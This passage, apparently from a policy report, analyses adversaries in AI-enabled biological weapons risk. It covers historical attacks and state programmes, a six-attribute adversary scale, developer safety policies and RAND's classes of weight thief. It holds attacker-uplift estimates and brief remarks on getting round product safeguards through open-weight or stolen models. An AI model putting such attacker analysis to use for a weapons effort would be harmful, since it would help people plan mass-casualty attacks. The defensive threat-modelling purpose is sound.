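### The Rajneeshee poisonings

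A much less ambitious attack had worked a decade earlier. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee, a religious commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, to keep local people from voting in an election. Nobody died, but the attack made 751 people ill, according to Zanders, and the group carried out no further attacks.

The Rajneeshees needed far less skill than Aum because they were trying to do far less. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) uses a salad-bar attack to show how likelihood and severity trade off. A more dangerous strain may be harder to get, which makes the attack less likely to work. If the attack does work, the illness is worse, but the outbreak may also bring a stronger public-health response. Choosing the more dangerous strain therefore doesn't necessarily cause more harm.

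AI would have added very little to the 1984 attack, since the group managed without it. The attack is therefore a poor guide to what AI could do for a group seeking mass casualties, and Aum's failure is a poor guide to small poisonings. Counting both as "biological attacks by groups" will make success look common and deaths look rare, which is true of neither small poisonings alone nor attempts at mass casualties alone.

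### What a group adds to an individual

Each extra member brings skills to a group but might also expose the project. The invented example below illustrates the rough size of these effects. It assumes that a project needs three skills, and that each person has a 10% chance of having each one and a 3% chance a year of exposing the project. The last column assumes that AI doubles each person's chance of having each skill, to 20%.

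| People doing the work | All three skills covered | Hidden for five years | Both | Both, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 86% | 0.09% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 63% | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 28% | 22% | 6.0% | 15.5% |

The lone actor's chance rises eightfold with AI but remains below 1%. The ten-person group's chance rises only about two and a half times, but that is the largest gain in percentage points. Three people with AI do slightly better than ten without it, because they have most of the skills and fewer ways of being caught. Only the pattern matters here, not the exact figures, because real groups choose members for their skills and skill is a matter of degree. The pattern also depends on AI supplying practical skill as readily as information, which is disputed.

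The table leaves out recovery from failure, where Aum was unusually strong. The sect returned to biological weapons at least twice after failing, and accidents didn't deter it. An organisation can replace people who lose heart and keep paying for the work, whereas most of the lone actors in Righetti's estimate soon give up. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, five attempts would give a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Aum's attempts were not independent, since the same people repeated many of the same mistakes. An adviser that helped a group learn from each failure would help a persistent group more than someone who tries once and stops. Danzig and colleagues accordingly treat a failed attack as a warning that the next one may work.

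Police attention set Aum back well before anyone uncovered its weapons. In autumn 1990 police arrested three of its leaders for a fraudulent land purchase. The sect took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police didn't know about. In 1993 neighbours complained about a smell from one of its buildings, and officers collected samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues call the police pursuit remarkably lax, but conclude that even occasional enforcement badly disrupted the programmes.

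The sect's size also made it easier to break up once the police did act, because it kept membership records, which a lone actor does not have. Officers found encrypted membership files in a car near Kyoto and used them to round up suspects, many on trivial charges such as failing to return a library book. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that more than 300 members were in custody by early May 1995.

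### Groups in recent threat analyses

Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, and to remain limited by their own expertise and ability to do the physical work. They argue that organised groups can turn better information into operational capacity because they can combine it with their skills and infrastructure. They want evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of user.

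*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* makes some of these distinctions explicit. Between its novices and its "moderately capable groups" of hundreds, it has highly skilled individuals and "somewhat capable groups", which have tens of researchers, doctoral expertise in narrow fields and possible access to university-type laboratories. The expert judgements it draws on differ by type of help:

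| Class | Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Laboratory troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Not among the main beneficiaries | Significant uplift |
| Highly skilled individuals | Considerable uplift | Significant uplift |
| Somewhat capable groups | Considerable uplift | Significant uplift |
| Moderately capable groups | Considerable uplift | Moderate uplift |

By these judgements, a group of tens of researchers stands to gain from both kinds of help, while a much larger one already has colleagues who can troubleshoot. But the ratings are hypotheses, because the evaluators tested models on questions and did not test groups of people using them. The evaluators could not rule out that most of the models had reached their early-warning level for biological and chemical risk, and they concluded that firmer claims would need more detailed threat models.

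Aum doesn't fit neatly into any of the four classes. It had more members and money than most of the organisations they describe, but roughly a dozen people from its inner circle carried out its attacks, and Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained in a different specialty. An analyst who classed Aum by its 10,000 members would have greatly overestimated the biological programme, and one who classed it by Endo's training would have missed the money and persistence that kept the programme going.

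## State programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq

A government can order scientists to work on a weapon, keep its own police away from the laboratory and pay for the work for decades. Most governments that have tried to make biological weapons used little of this power. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Most never had an effective weapon and had fewer than 100 staff, which made them closer in size to Aum's programme than to the Soviet Union's.

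An analyst who names "a state" as the adversary has specified very little. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes, two of the better-documented ones, had little in common except government backing.

| | Soviet Union | Iraq before 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | More than 60 years | About six years, after a failed start in the 1970s |
| Staff | Tens of thousands | Probably hundreds at most |
| Organisation | Military institutes and an ostensibly civilian network | An offshoot of the chemical weapons programme |
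| Result | Weapons for large-scale release, with no confirmed use in war | Hastily made weapons, deployed in 1991 and never used |
| Main limits | Unclear military purpose, then political collapse | Time, experience, imported supplies, then defeat and inspections |

### The Soviet programme

In 1975 the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, and then enlarged its weapons programme. Part of the work ran through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Its real job was to manage a secret project on genetically engineered pathogens, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, in its summary of a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, estimates that Biopreparat had between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens.

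Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected from Biopreparat in 1989, described a Soviet programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

A shortage of money or scientists hardly limited the programme, but it's not clear what the weapons were for. Cross and Carus question whether the Soviet armed forces ever had a doctrine for using them on the battlefield, because so little evidence of one has come to light. Soviet leaders believed that the United States had never ended its own programme, and this belief helped to keep theirs going. Mikhail Gorbachev tried and failed to close down the Soviet programme. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, more than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left, many of them for Western laboratories.

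The Soviet programme also killed people by accident. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby. A threat model that covers only deliberate attacks would omit such accidents.

### Iraq's programme

Iraq began its second attempt to develop biological weapons around 1985, during its war with Iran. Several of the senior scientists had trained at British or American universities. They started out inside the chemical weapons establishment and could use its buildings, managers and munitions, which saved much time.

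Iraq's biological weapons programme ran short of time after the country invaded Kuwait in August 1990, because its leaders wanted usable weapons within months. By January 1991 the programme had filled bombs and missile warheads and moved them to deployment sites, though many later analysts doubted that these weapons would have worked well.

Much of this is public because Iraq lost the war and had to accept UN inspectors. Iraqi officials denied for four years that the country had had an offensive programme. The inspectors compared foreign suppliers' records with what Iraq's hospitals and industry could plausibly have needed, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. It admitted making weapons a few weeks later, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the programme, fled to Jordan. Even then, the inspectors could not fully verify Iraq's account.

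Military defeat and the inspections explain the end of Iraq's programme better than regime change does, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003. Cross and Carus, however, list it among several programmes that ended largely because of regime change.

An AI adviser would have had little to offer the Soviet programme, which had its own specialists. Iraq had fewer experts and much less time, so good advice might have prevented some mistakes, but it could not have supplied the imports Iraq's programme depended on.

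### Suspected programmes today

The US State Department (2025) criticises four countries in what appears to be its latest public compliance report, which covers 2024. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and its members have made only a political commitment to exchange yearly declarations, so those declarations are the closest thing to a regular response to such criticism.

| Country | US assessment | What its government has declared |
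|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and violates the BWC | "Nothing new to declare" on its biodefence work |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and violates the BWC | Nothing relevant to report, in 1990; no declaration since |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research and development | No biodefence programme, only some defensive studies; two incomplete declarations since 2011 |
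| China | Past activities raise concerns; no finding of a current offensive programme | Declarations every year, none of which mentions an offensive programme in the past |

Iran and North Korea have denied for years that they have biological weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China has always supported a complete ban. But The Washington Times (2022) reported that Chinese officials had refused for the second year in a row to meet American officials about compliance.

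Russia in turn accuses the United States of funding weapons laboratories in Ukraine. In September 2026 its deputy foreign minister complained that neither country had answered Russia's questions, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. Ukraine denies the charge, and the UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about any such violation.

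In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US intelligence chief, lent the accusation some support by releasing material on about 40 American laboratories in Ukraine. According to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, two of the slides in the release came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing. Al Mauroni, a former biodefence official at the US Defense Department, called the release a "nothing burger".

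The State Department's findings also need some caution, because the public version gives conclusions but little of the intelligence behind them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made the same complaint about the 2020 edition. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were less certain than the State Department about Russia. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, in 2012 they thought it possible that parts of an offensive programme survived, but also possible that the situation was better than people feared. Nobody outside knew what had gone on in three military facilities since 1992.

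Intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated biological weapons programmes. Cross and Carus note that the Allies overestimated Germany's programme in the Second World War and missed the extent of Japan's. In 2003, the United States went to war partly over an Iraqi biological programme that no longer existed.

In May 2026 testimony, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank usually hawkish on Beijing, judged that the Chinese military is probably not developing offensive biological weapons now, though it has the foundation for a programme. The State Department says China can probably use publicly available AI tools for work related to such weapons, but does not claim that it is doing so.

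### What AI adds for a state

States start with more capability than novices, so they gain less from AI in relative terms, but their starting capability varies widely. The invented figures below assume that AI halves each actor's chance of failing at planning and has no effect on laboratory work.

| Actor | Planning, without and with AI | Production | Both, without AI | Both, with AI | Gain in points |
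|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20%, 60% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| Moderately resourced state | 60%, 80% | 40% | 24% | 32% | 8 |
| Very large state programme | 95%, 97.5% | 90% | 85.5% | 87.8% | 2.3 |

The novice's chance of success triples, the moderately resourced state's rises by a third, and the largest programme's rises by about 3%. The moderately resourced state gains the most in percentage points. The gain is half the planning failure rate multiplied by the chance of success at production, so it is small for anyone who rarely fails at planning or can't do the laboratory work. A state like Iraq makes enough planning mistakes for AI's corrections to matter, and has staff who can act on them.

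The chance of success is a crude measure of AI's effect on the largest programmes, because AI might help them make a more harmful weapon, or make one sooner. These effects could be large in absolute terms, particularly for programmes with the proprietary data and automated laboratories that Chan and colleagues mention.

AI could also make a programme smaller by replacing some of its staff, and a government might then worry less about exposure. Cross and Carus think intelligence methods largely cannot detect small covert programmes, whereas dedicated units, training and exercises reveal large ones.

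AI developers can do little about most of this through their products. The strongest states can train their own models or try to steal weights, the threat that RAND's five classes address, and any state can download open models. Specialised biological software, which mainly helps experts, is also widely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

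A weapons institute would have good reason to avoid an American chatbot even if it answered every question, because the company might keep the conversations and the US government might obtain them. Product safeguards therefore mainly stop states that have no alternative or are careless about secrecy.

### What holds states back

An enemy can retaliate against a government's territory, economy and leaders. Asahara, who wanted to bring about an apocalypse, was much harder to threaten.

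Iraq's behaviour suggests that the threat of retaliation affects whether a state uses such weapons. In the 1980s it used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, and suffered little for it. In 1991 it faced a coalition that had nuclear weapons, and it used neither chemical nor biological weapons. Iraqi officials later told the inspectors that commanders had authority to launch both if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. Iraq's restraint in 1991 is consistent with deterrence, but its leaders may also have doubted that the weapons would work.

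Treaties have a weaker record. The BWC didn't stop the Soviet programme, but it forced the programme into hiding, which raised its costs. Cross and Carus think the main restraint is that biological weapons aren't much use to an army. They find only one large-scale use by a state, Japan's against China in the Second World War, and suggest that COVID-19 has made a contagious weapon even less attractive. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?* likewise quotes the view that these weapons are too unwieldy and imprecise for most states' purposes.

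If states refrain from building biological weapons because the weapons are not useful, better technology could weaken that restraint. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* argues that AI and gene editing are already removing many of the obstacles that made biological weapons impractical. Cross and Carus reply that usefulness, bureaucratic politics and perceived threats have driven states' decisions more than scientific progress has, and they see little reason to expect an arms race.

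Mauroni and Cross (2025), in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, argue that new biotechnology has transformed the threat and that American planning is out of date. This is compatible with Cross's other work, because even if very few states want biological weapons, those few could make weapons unlike earlier ones.

Cross and Carus concede that for most past programmes nobody knows exactly why the government started them. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says there has been little rigorous discussion of how to discourage states from building biological weapons, compared with the large literature on nuclear deterrence.

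### Cyber powers, middling states and sponsors

For an AI developer, at least three kinds of state need separate threat models.

The top cyber powers may be able to steal a model whatever its developer does, and those with strong AI industries can build their own. These states also need a model's help least. Retaliation and diplomacy probably restrain them more than any safeguard a company could add to a chatbot, so the developer's main contribution is securing the model's weights.

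Moderately resourced states stand to gain more. A country in Iraq's position has too few trained people and may have no frontier model of its own. It would probably rely on open-weight models, unless it could buy a stolen model or get one from an ally. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy formerly had a threshold for models that could substantially help such programmes.

A state could give an armed group it sponsors money, premises, trained staff or a copy of an AI model, and then deny involvement. Such help could have given Aum much of what it lacked. No state is publicly confirmed to have given a terrorist group biological weapons, and a sponsor would have to worry about losing control of the group and taking the blame. Still, some governments value deniability. Cross and Carus report that most programmes since the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and concentrated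 on assassination. The threat of retaliation does less to deter a government that expects nobody to trace the attack to it.

A government can belong to more than one of these categories, but few have a sponsor's deniability, a cyber power's hackers and the Soviet Union's staff. A threat model should therefore not assume that a "state actor" has all three.

### Is AI safety too focused on the lone virus terrorist?

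In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an article for TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) criticise companies and their advisers for treating a "lone wolf virus terrorist" as the most serious threat and leaving states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Rebecca Hersman used to run the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank.

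They also object to the focus on pandemics. Chemical weapons, explosives and non-contagious biological agents involve different technical steps, so a model that does badly on tests about viruses might still help with these other weapons. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes their article and agrees that AI-induced pandemics get too much attention. Righetti, whose estimate is about this kind of lone actor, calls it "just one narrow AI biological misuse pathway" and says that state misuse needs separate analysis.

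Researchers have mostly measured how much AI helps novices, not how much it would help an experienced team like one a state or well-funded group could assemble.

There is still a good case for prioritising lone actors. In Righetti's AI scenario, the number of people capable of an attack rises roughly tenfold, to about a million, while the number of capable states hardly changes. People who expect to die or don't care about being caught are also very hard to deter. Finally, product safeguards, which developers control, affect lone actors more than other adversaries.

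A rough calculation also suggests that AI adds more to the risk from lone actors than to the risk from states, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. One large-scale use by a state in about 125 years is a rate of 0.8% a year. If AI raised every state programme's chance of success by a third, as it did for the moderately resourced state in the table, and nothing else changed, that rate would rise by about 0.27 percentage points, compared with a rise of 0.85 points in Righetti's figure for lone actors.

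Both numbers are uncertain. No state has used biological weapons on a large scale since 1945, so the rate for states is probably lower now, but a state's attack could kill many more people. Righetti's increase is based on more help in the laboratory than the 2025 trial found.

The charge of neglect is strongest for organised groups. They may have to use the same commercial products as a lone actor and can be just as hard to deter, but they are better able to do the laboratory work. Developers could learn more about them by running uplift studies with small teams of trained biologists as well as with novices working alone.

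Similar studies could show how much a model would help a state's scientists, but not which governments want a weapon or what their laboratories can already do. Hersman and Nelson point out that companies lack the classified intelligence to judge this, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users and knowledge of the models. They propose joint teams of people with security clearances who could look at both kinds of information.

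## A six-attribute scale for describing adversaries

Labels such as "small group" and "state" hide most of what set Aum Shinrikyo apart from other groups, and Iraq from the Soviet Union.

James Q. Zhang, a master's student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes rating adversaries on six separate attributes instead. (This is a different Zhang from the lead author of the study of novices on computer-based biology tasks.) Zhang wrote the proposal, which is not an adopted standard, as a capstone thesis in June 2026 and posted it as a preprint in August.

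### The attributes and their tiers

An analyst gives the actor a tier on each attribute, so a profile is six numbers. The numbers can differ widely, as they would for a skilled scientist with no money.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Runs its own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes model weights | Does what the field thought impossible |
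| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Works and troubleshoots independently | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person, or two to four sharing all the work | About 4–12 people, informal leadership | 12–30 people with defined roles | 30–100 people under central command | 100 or more, in a lasting institution |
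| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Access to restricted facilities | Its own purpose-built facilities | Large facilities, sustained over time | (no fifth tier) |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Zhang drew the attributes from four earlier works on biological weapons, deterrence and hacking, including RAND's study of who might steal model weights. Each set of tiers has its own origin.

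The technical tiers adapt a vocabulary from STIX, a standard format that companies and governments use to share information about hackers. They also indicate how an actor would access a model. People in tier 1 need a developer's product, those in tier 2 can run an open-weight or stolen copy, and those in tier 4 can retrain it.

To rate domain knowledge, Zhang combined a psychological model of how novices become experts with the sociologist Harry Collins's classification of tacit knowledge. Zhang took a middle category, the "sub-expert", from Ouagrham-Gormley's work. A sub-expert knows the theory of a discipline but has no practical experience of weapons work. The rating covers only what actors know without AI, because otherwise an evaluator couldn't tell what the model had added.

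The organisational tiers are based mainly on a study of 254 cases from a database of terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2007. Each step up adds one property: leadership, then specialised roles, then central command, and finally an institution that retains knowledge when its members leave.

Infrastructure is what an actor already has, as distinct from what it could still buy with its money. Zhang separates infrastructure tiers 2 and 3 by ownership. A university can revoke a student's access to its laboratory, but a group that owns its laboratory can't lose access this way.

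The money tiers come from records of what attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in today's money, and Aum's sarin programme about $69 million. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because there are so few expensive cases.

Zhang based the time attribute on an American study of terrorism, which had usable dates for only 272 of its 1,360 cases, and a report on how long hackers stay in a network before anyone notices them. Zhang acknowledges that the first measures preparation and the second measures intrusion. The thesis also mistakenly gives the range for the middle half of the terrorist cases as 20 to about 95 days. Its own quartile boundaries put the upper end at 285 days and make 95 days the median. By those boundaries, at least a quarter of the plots lasted more than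 six months and belong in the top tier, so durations that long are less exceptional than the scale makes them look.

Other schemes use fewer attributes or different ones. Batalis divides people by scientific knowledge alone. A 2024 report by Cassidy Nelson and others at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, separates individuals from groups and rates each on four abilities: AI research, training foundation models, customising existing models, and biological research. Three of the four concern AI, which Zhang covers with one attribute. The Centre's scheme therefore better distinguishes a team that can adapt a biological design tool from one that could train its own. But it doesn't rate money, premises or time separately, and these accounted for much of the difference between Aum and the lone actors in Righetti's estimate.

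### How twelve developers describe the adversary

Zhang also collected every description of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear adversary in the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by 21 April 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had listed the same twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).

| Developer | Who the adversary is |
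|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject |
| Anthropic | For known weapons, individuals or small teams with basic technical backgrounds; for novel ones, expert-backed teams and stronger actors |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience; a "determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert |
| Meta | Actors of low, moderate or high skill; small cells; groups with extensive resources |
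| Microsoft | People with a STEM education; experts with doctorates |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background; experts; non-state actors; terrorists |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | Not described |

So a third of the developers describe no such adversary. xAI (2025) refers only to a "bad actor" or "malicious actor", although it breaks the making of a biological weapon into steps and lists those its models should not help with. xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions in an internal test, and this limit does not depend on who might be asking. The document does specify an adversary for theft, saying that xAI aims to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information.

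The other eight mostly describe what the adversary knows. Seven mention skill or education, and Google DeepMind mentions only resources, which could mean money, equipment or staff. Only G42 says what the adversary can do with AI. None of the biological descriptions gives a sum of money or a length of time. The most precise profile in the survey is Magic's description of a hacker, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power.

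Zhang points out that developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have said very little publicly about adversaries, though they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The survey covers only companies with published policies, so it can't show how these developers think about the problem privately. It is also going out of date, because xAI (2026) issued a new framework at the end of June.

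### Why results for different adversaries don't compare

Differences in participants' starting skill can distort comparisons of uplift figures. Suppose a model raises everyone who uses it to a score of 60% on a planning test. One company tests it on undergraduates who score 10% unaided and reports sixfold uplift. Another tests it on people with doctorates who score 40% unaided and reports 1.5-fold uplift. A third company has a weaker model that raises undergraduates from 10% to only 30%, and reports threefold uplift. Anyone comparing the three reports would conclude that the weaker model was twice as dangerous as the one tested on people with doctorates.

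This happens with real trials too. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* compares two. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 2.53. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3 when people with no training, or with some training and practical experience, planned an attack. Opus 4 is the later model and probably the more helpful one, but Anthropic did not explicitly state its participants' skill level, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap. Anthropic's control group scored about 25%, so no model could have shown more than fourfold uplift in that trial. If the control group had scored 5%, twentyfold uplift would have been possible.

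Tests without human participants have the same problem, because the evaluator still has to decide how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a task 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. The higher figure applies to an adversary with the time and money for a hundred attempts and the knowledge to recognise the one that worked. For an adversary who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, even the lower figure is too high. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* distinguishes four classes of adversary in its expert judgements, but its automated tests are meant to cover "malicious individuals or groups" in general, which leaves open questions such as how many attempts to allow.

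Zhang compares the situation with ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Scores from six major agencies correlate at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies chose different attributes to measure.

Zhang suggests specifying the adversary in advance, as medical researchers register a trial before they run it. Developers would rate their adversaries on all six attributes in their safety policies. With each new model, they would explain how the evaluations matched those ratings. Outside auditors would check both the ratings and the explanations, and a public registry would keep the results, with dangerous details removed.

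Although developers disagree about which adversaries matter, Zhang argues that they can still share a vocabulary, and that doing so makes their disagreements easier to see. That seems right, but if two companies used the scale to describe different adversaries, it would only show them why their results couldn't be compared.

### Two profiles from the thesis

Zhang fills in the scale for two invented actors. The first is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone and can use a shared university laboratory.

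| Attribute | Radicalised researcher | Criminal hacking group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 | 3 |
| Domain knowledge | 3 | 2 |
| Organisation | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 3 |
| Money | 1 | 3 |
| Time | 4 | 2 |

The researcher already knows the science, so Zhang suggests recruiting participants with doctorates and testing whether a model helps them with planning and logistics. The five hackers know little about their target, so the better test for them is whether the model quickly supplies the knowledge they lack. An evaluator who called both adversaries "moderately capable" would probably design the same test for each.

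Some of the ratings don't match Zhang's own definitions. The researcher is described as having little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which is tier 1, but gets tier 2, which is for people who run their own models. The hackers have "intermediate" fluency with AI, Zhang's name for tier 2, but get tier 3. They rent their infrastructure, and tier 3 is for actors who own it. These are small errors in an illustration, but a different analyst would have little chance of reproducing the ratings from the descriptions.

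### A graduate, a sect and a state

The next three profiles apply the scale to actors from the preceding sections. They are not Zhang's, and other readers might well change some of the ratings by a tier.

| Attribute | STEM graduate acting alone | Aum's biological programme | Moderately resourced state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 1 | No rating | 3–4 |
| Domain knowledge | 2 | 3 | 3–4 |
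| Organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 1 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Money | 2–3 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Time | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The graduate is the novice in Righetti's estimate, who can raise between $10,000 and $100,000. Tier 2 for knowledge is too high for some of these people, since they include engineers and mathematicians. Time is harder to rate, because most serious attempts would end within three months (tier 4), while most of the successful ones would last at least a year (tier 5). An evaluation based on the length of a typical attempt would therefore leave out the people most likely to succeed.

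Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial were close to this profile in knowledge and time, but Hong and colleagues gave them a laboratory, which put them in tier 2 for infrastructure rather than the graduate's tier 1.

Aum gets no rating for technical sophistication because it broke up long before there were chatbots. It is in tier 3 for knowledge because its biologists had advanced training in a neighbouring field. The rating for organisation covers only the inner circle that did the weapons work, since the sect as a whole would be in tier 5. The rating for money is uncertain because the $69 million was spent on sarin, a chemical weapon. To test a model against a modern group like this, an evaluator would want a small team of trained biologists who divide the work and use the model over many sessions.

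The state is in roughly Iraq's position, with hundreds of staff and well-trained scientists who lack experience with weapons. Its technical rating is based on the assumption that it can hire engineers to adapt an open-weight model today. Evaluating the risk from such a state would require experts, a model with its refusals removed, and a large budget. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they had more computing power per task, so an evaluation that uses little computing power may underestimate what a well-funded adversary could get from the same model.

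The top tiers have no upper limit, so the state and the sect get the same score for time and possibly for money. The far larger Soviet programme would also get a 5 for organisation, money and time. The scale therefore separates a student from a sect much better than it separates one state from another. That is tolerable for a developer mainly worried about what customers can do with its product, but more of a problem for a developer trying to find out which governments its model would help.

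### What the ratings leave out

The six ratings do not cover intent. Zhang's researcher is "ideologically committed", but that does not affect the profile. An intelligence service that wants to kill one defector could have the same ratings as one preparing for a war. The ratings also do not show how many such actors exist. These omissions matter little for an uplift trial, which measures what people could do if they tried, but they matter a great deal for a risk estimate such as Righetti's.

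Zhang checked the scale against a published list of 13 conditions for a good taxonomy and judged that it met them. This was a self-assessment. A more useful test would be to have several analysts rate the same actor and compare their ratings. The scale allows 12,500 combinations of tiers, most of which probably don't describe any real actor. Developers could test against a handful at most, and Zhang offers no method for choosing them.

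The knowledge tiers depend on the disputed idea that tacit knowledge is an important barrier to making biological weapons. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on this idea and may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If they are right, someone in tier 2 who can follow a protocol is closer to tier 4 than Zhang's definitions imply. But the Norwegian case is weak evidence about biology if Danzig was right that chemical work depends less on hands-on skill than biological work does.

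Actors can also change tiers. A researcher who loses a university job drops from tier 2 to tier 1 for infrastructure, and a group with a state sponsor could quickly gain a laboratory. Aum could have gained expertise by recruiting a bacteriologist. Iraq's rating for time would have fallen from 5 to 4 when the invasion of Kuwait left it only months to produce usable weapons, and its need for help increased at the same time.

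Zhang allows analysts to give a range of tiers where they are unsure, which helps with some of this. It helps less with open-weight models, because a developer has to choose which adversaries to consider before release, and people may use the model for years afterwards. If the software for running models becomes easier to use, the STEM graduate will move from tier 1 to tier 2 for technical sophistication, even with the same skills.

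## RAND's five classes of weight thief

Zhang's scale gives each adversary six ratings. One of its sources, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), puts attackers on a single scale from OC1 to OC5. RAND could use one scale because its question was narrower. It asked what a developer would have to do to stop a given attacker from copying a model's weights. The scale does not measure what the attacker knows about biology, even though the RAND centre that produced it works on biological threats.

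RAND concentrated on weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights still needs computers and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent for about 750 words. (It converts this to $0.0065 per word, but must mean per thousand words.)

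### The five classes

OC stands for operational capacity. The table follows RAND's definitions as reprinted in its follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The budgets are upper limits for one operation.

| Class | People | Skill | Time | Budget | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
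| OC2: opportunistic professionals | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | 10 | Experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: insiders | Usually 1 | Much less than a syndicate | No set figure | Much less than a syndicate | A job with significant access |
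| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 | Experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years ahead of public knowledge in the same fields | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

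The classes describe operations rather than actors. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks targets at random. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a state would become an OC5 adversary only if its leaders made stealing a particular model one of their top priorities.

OC3 and OC4 both have a budget of $100,000 per person. They differ mainly in the number of people, the range of professions and government backing. RAND warns against judging states by the price of an attack, because they reuse the tools they build, so later operations cost them little.

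Insiders don't fit the scale well. RAND says that each class has all the capacities of the classes below it, but a disgruntled researcher has fewer resources than a syndicate and much better access. RAND puts the two in the same class because defending against either costs about the same, although the necessary measures only partly overlap.

AI could also move attackers up the scale. Each definition covers operations "comparable to" a certain number of people, so a single hacker whose AI tools did the work of ten professionals could count as OC3. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, predicts in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will give less-resourced attackers more power.

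### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. They range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Most have real precedents. RAND also included a few that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, or that several experts knew of from unpublished cases.

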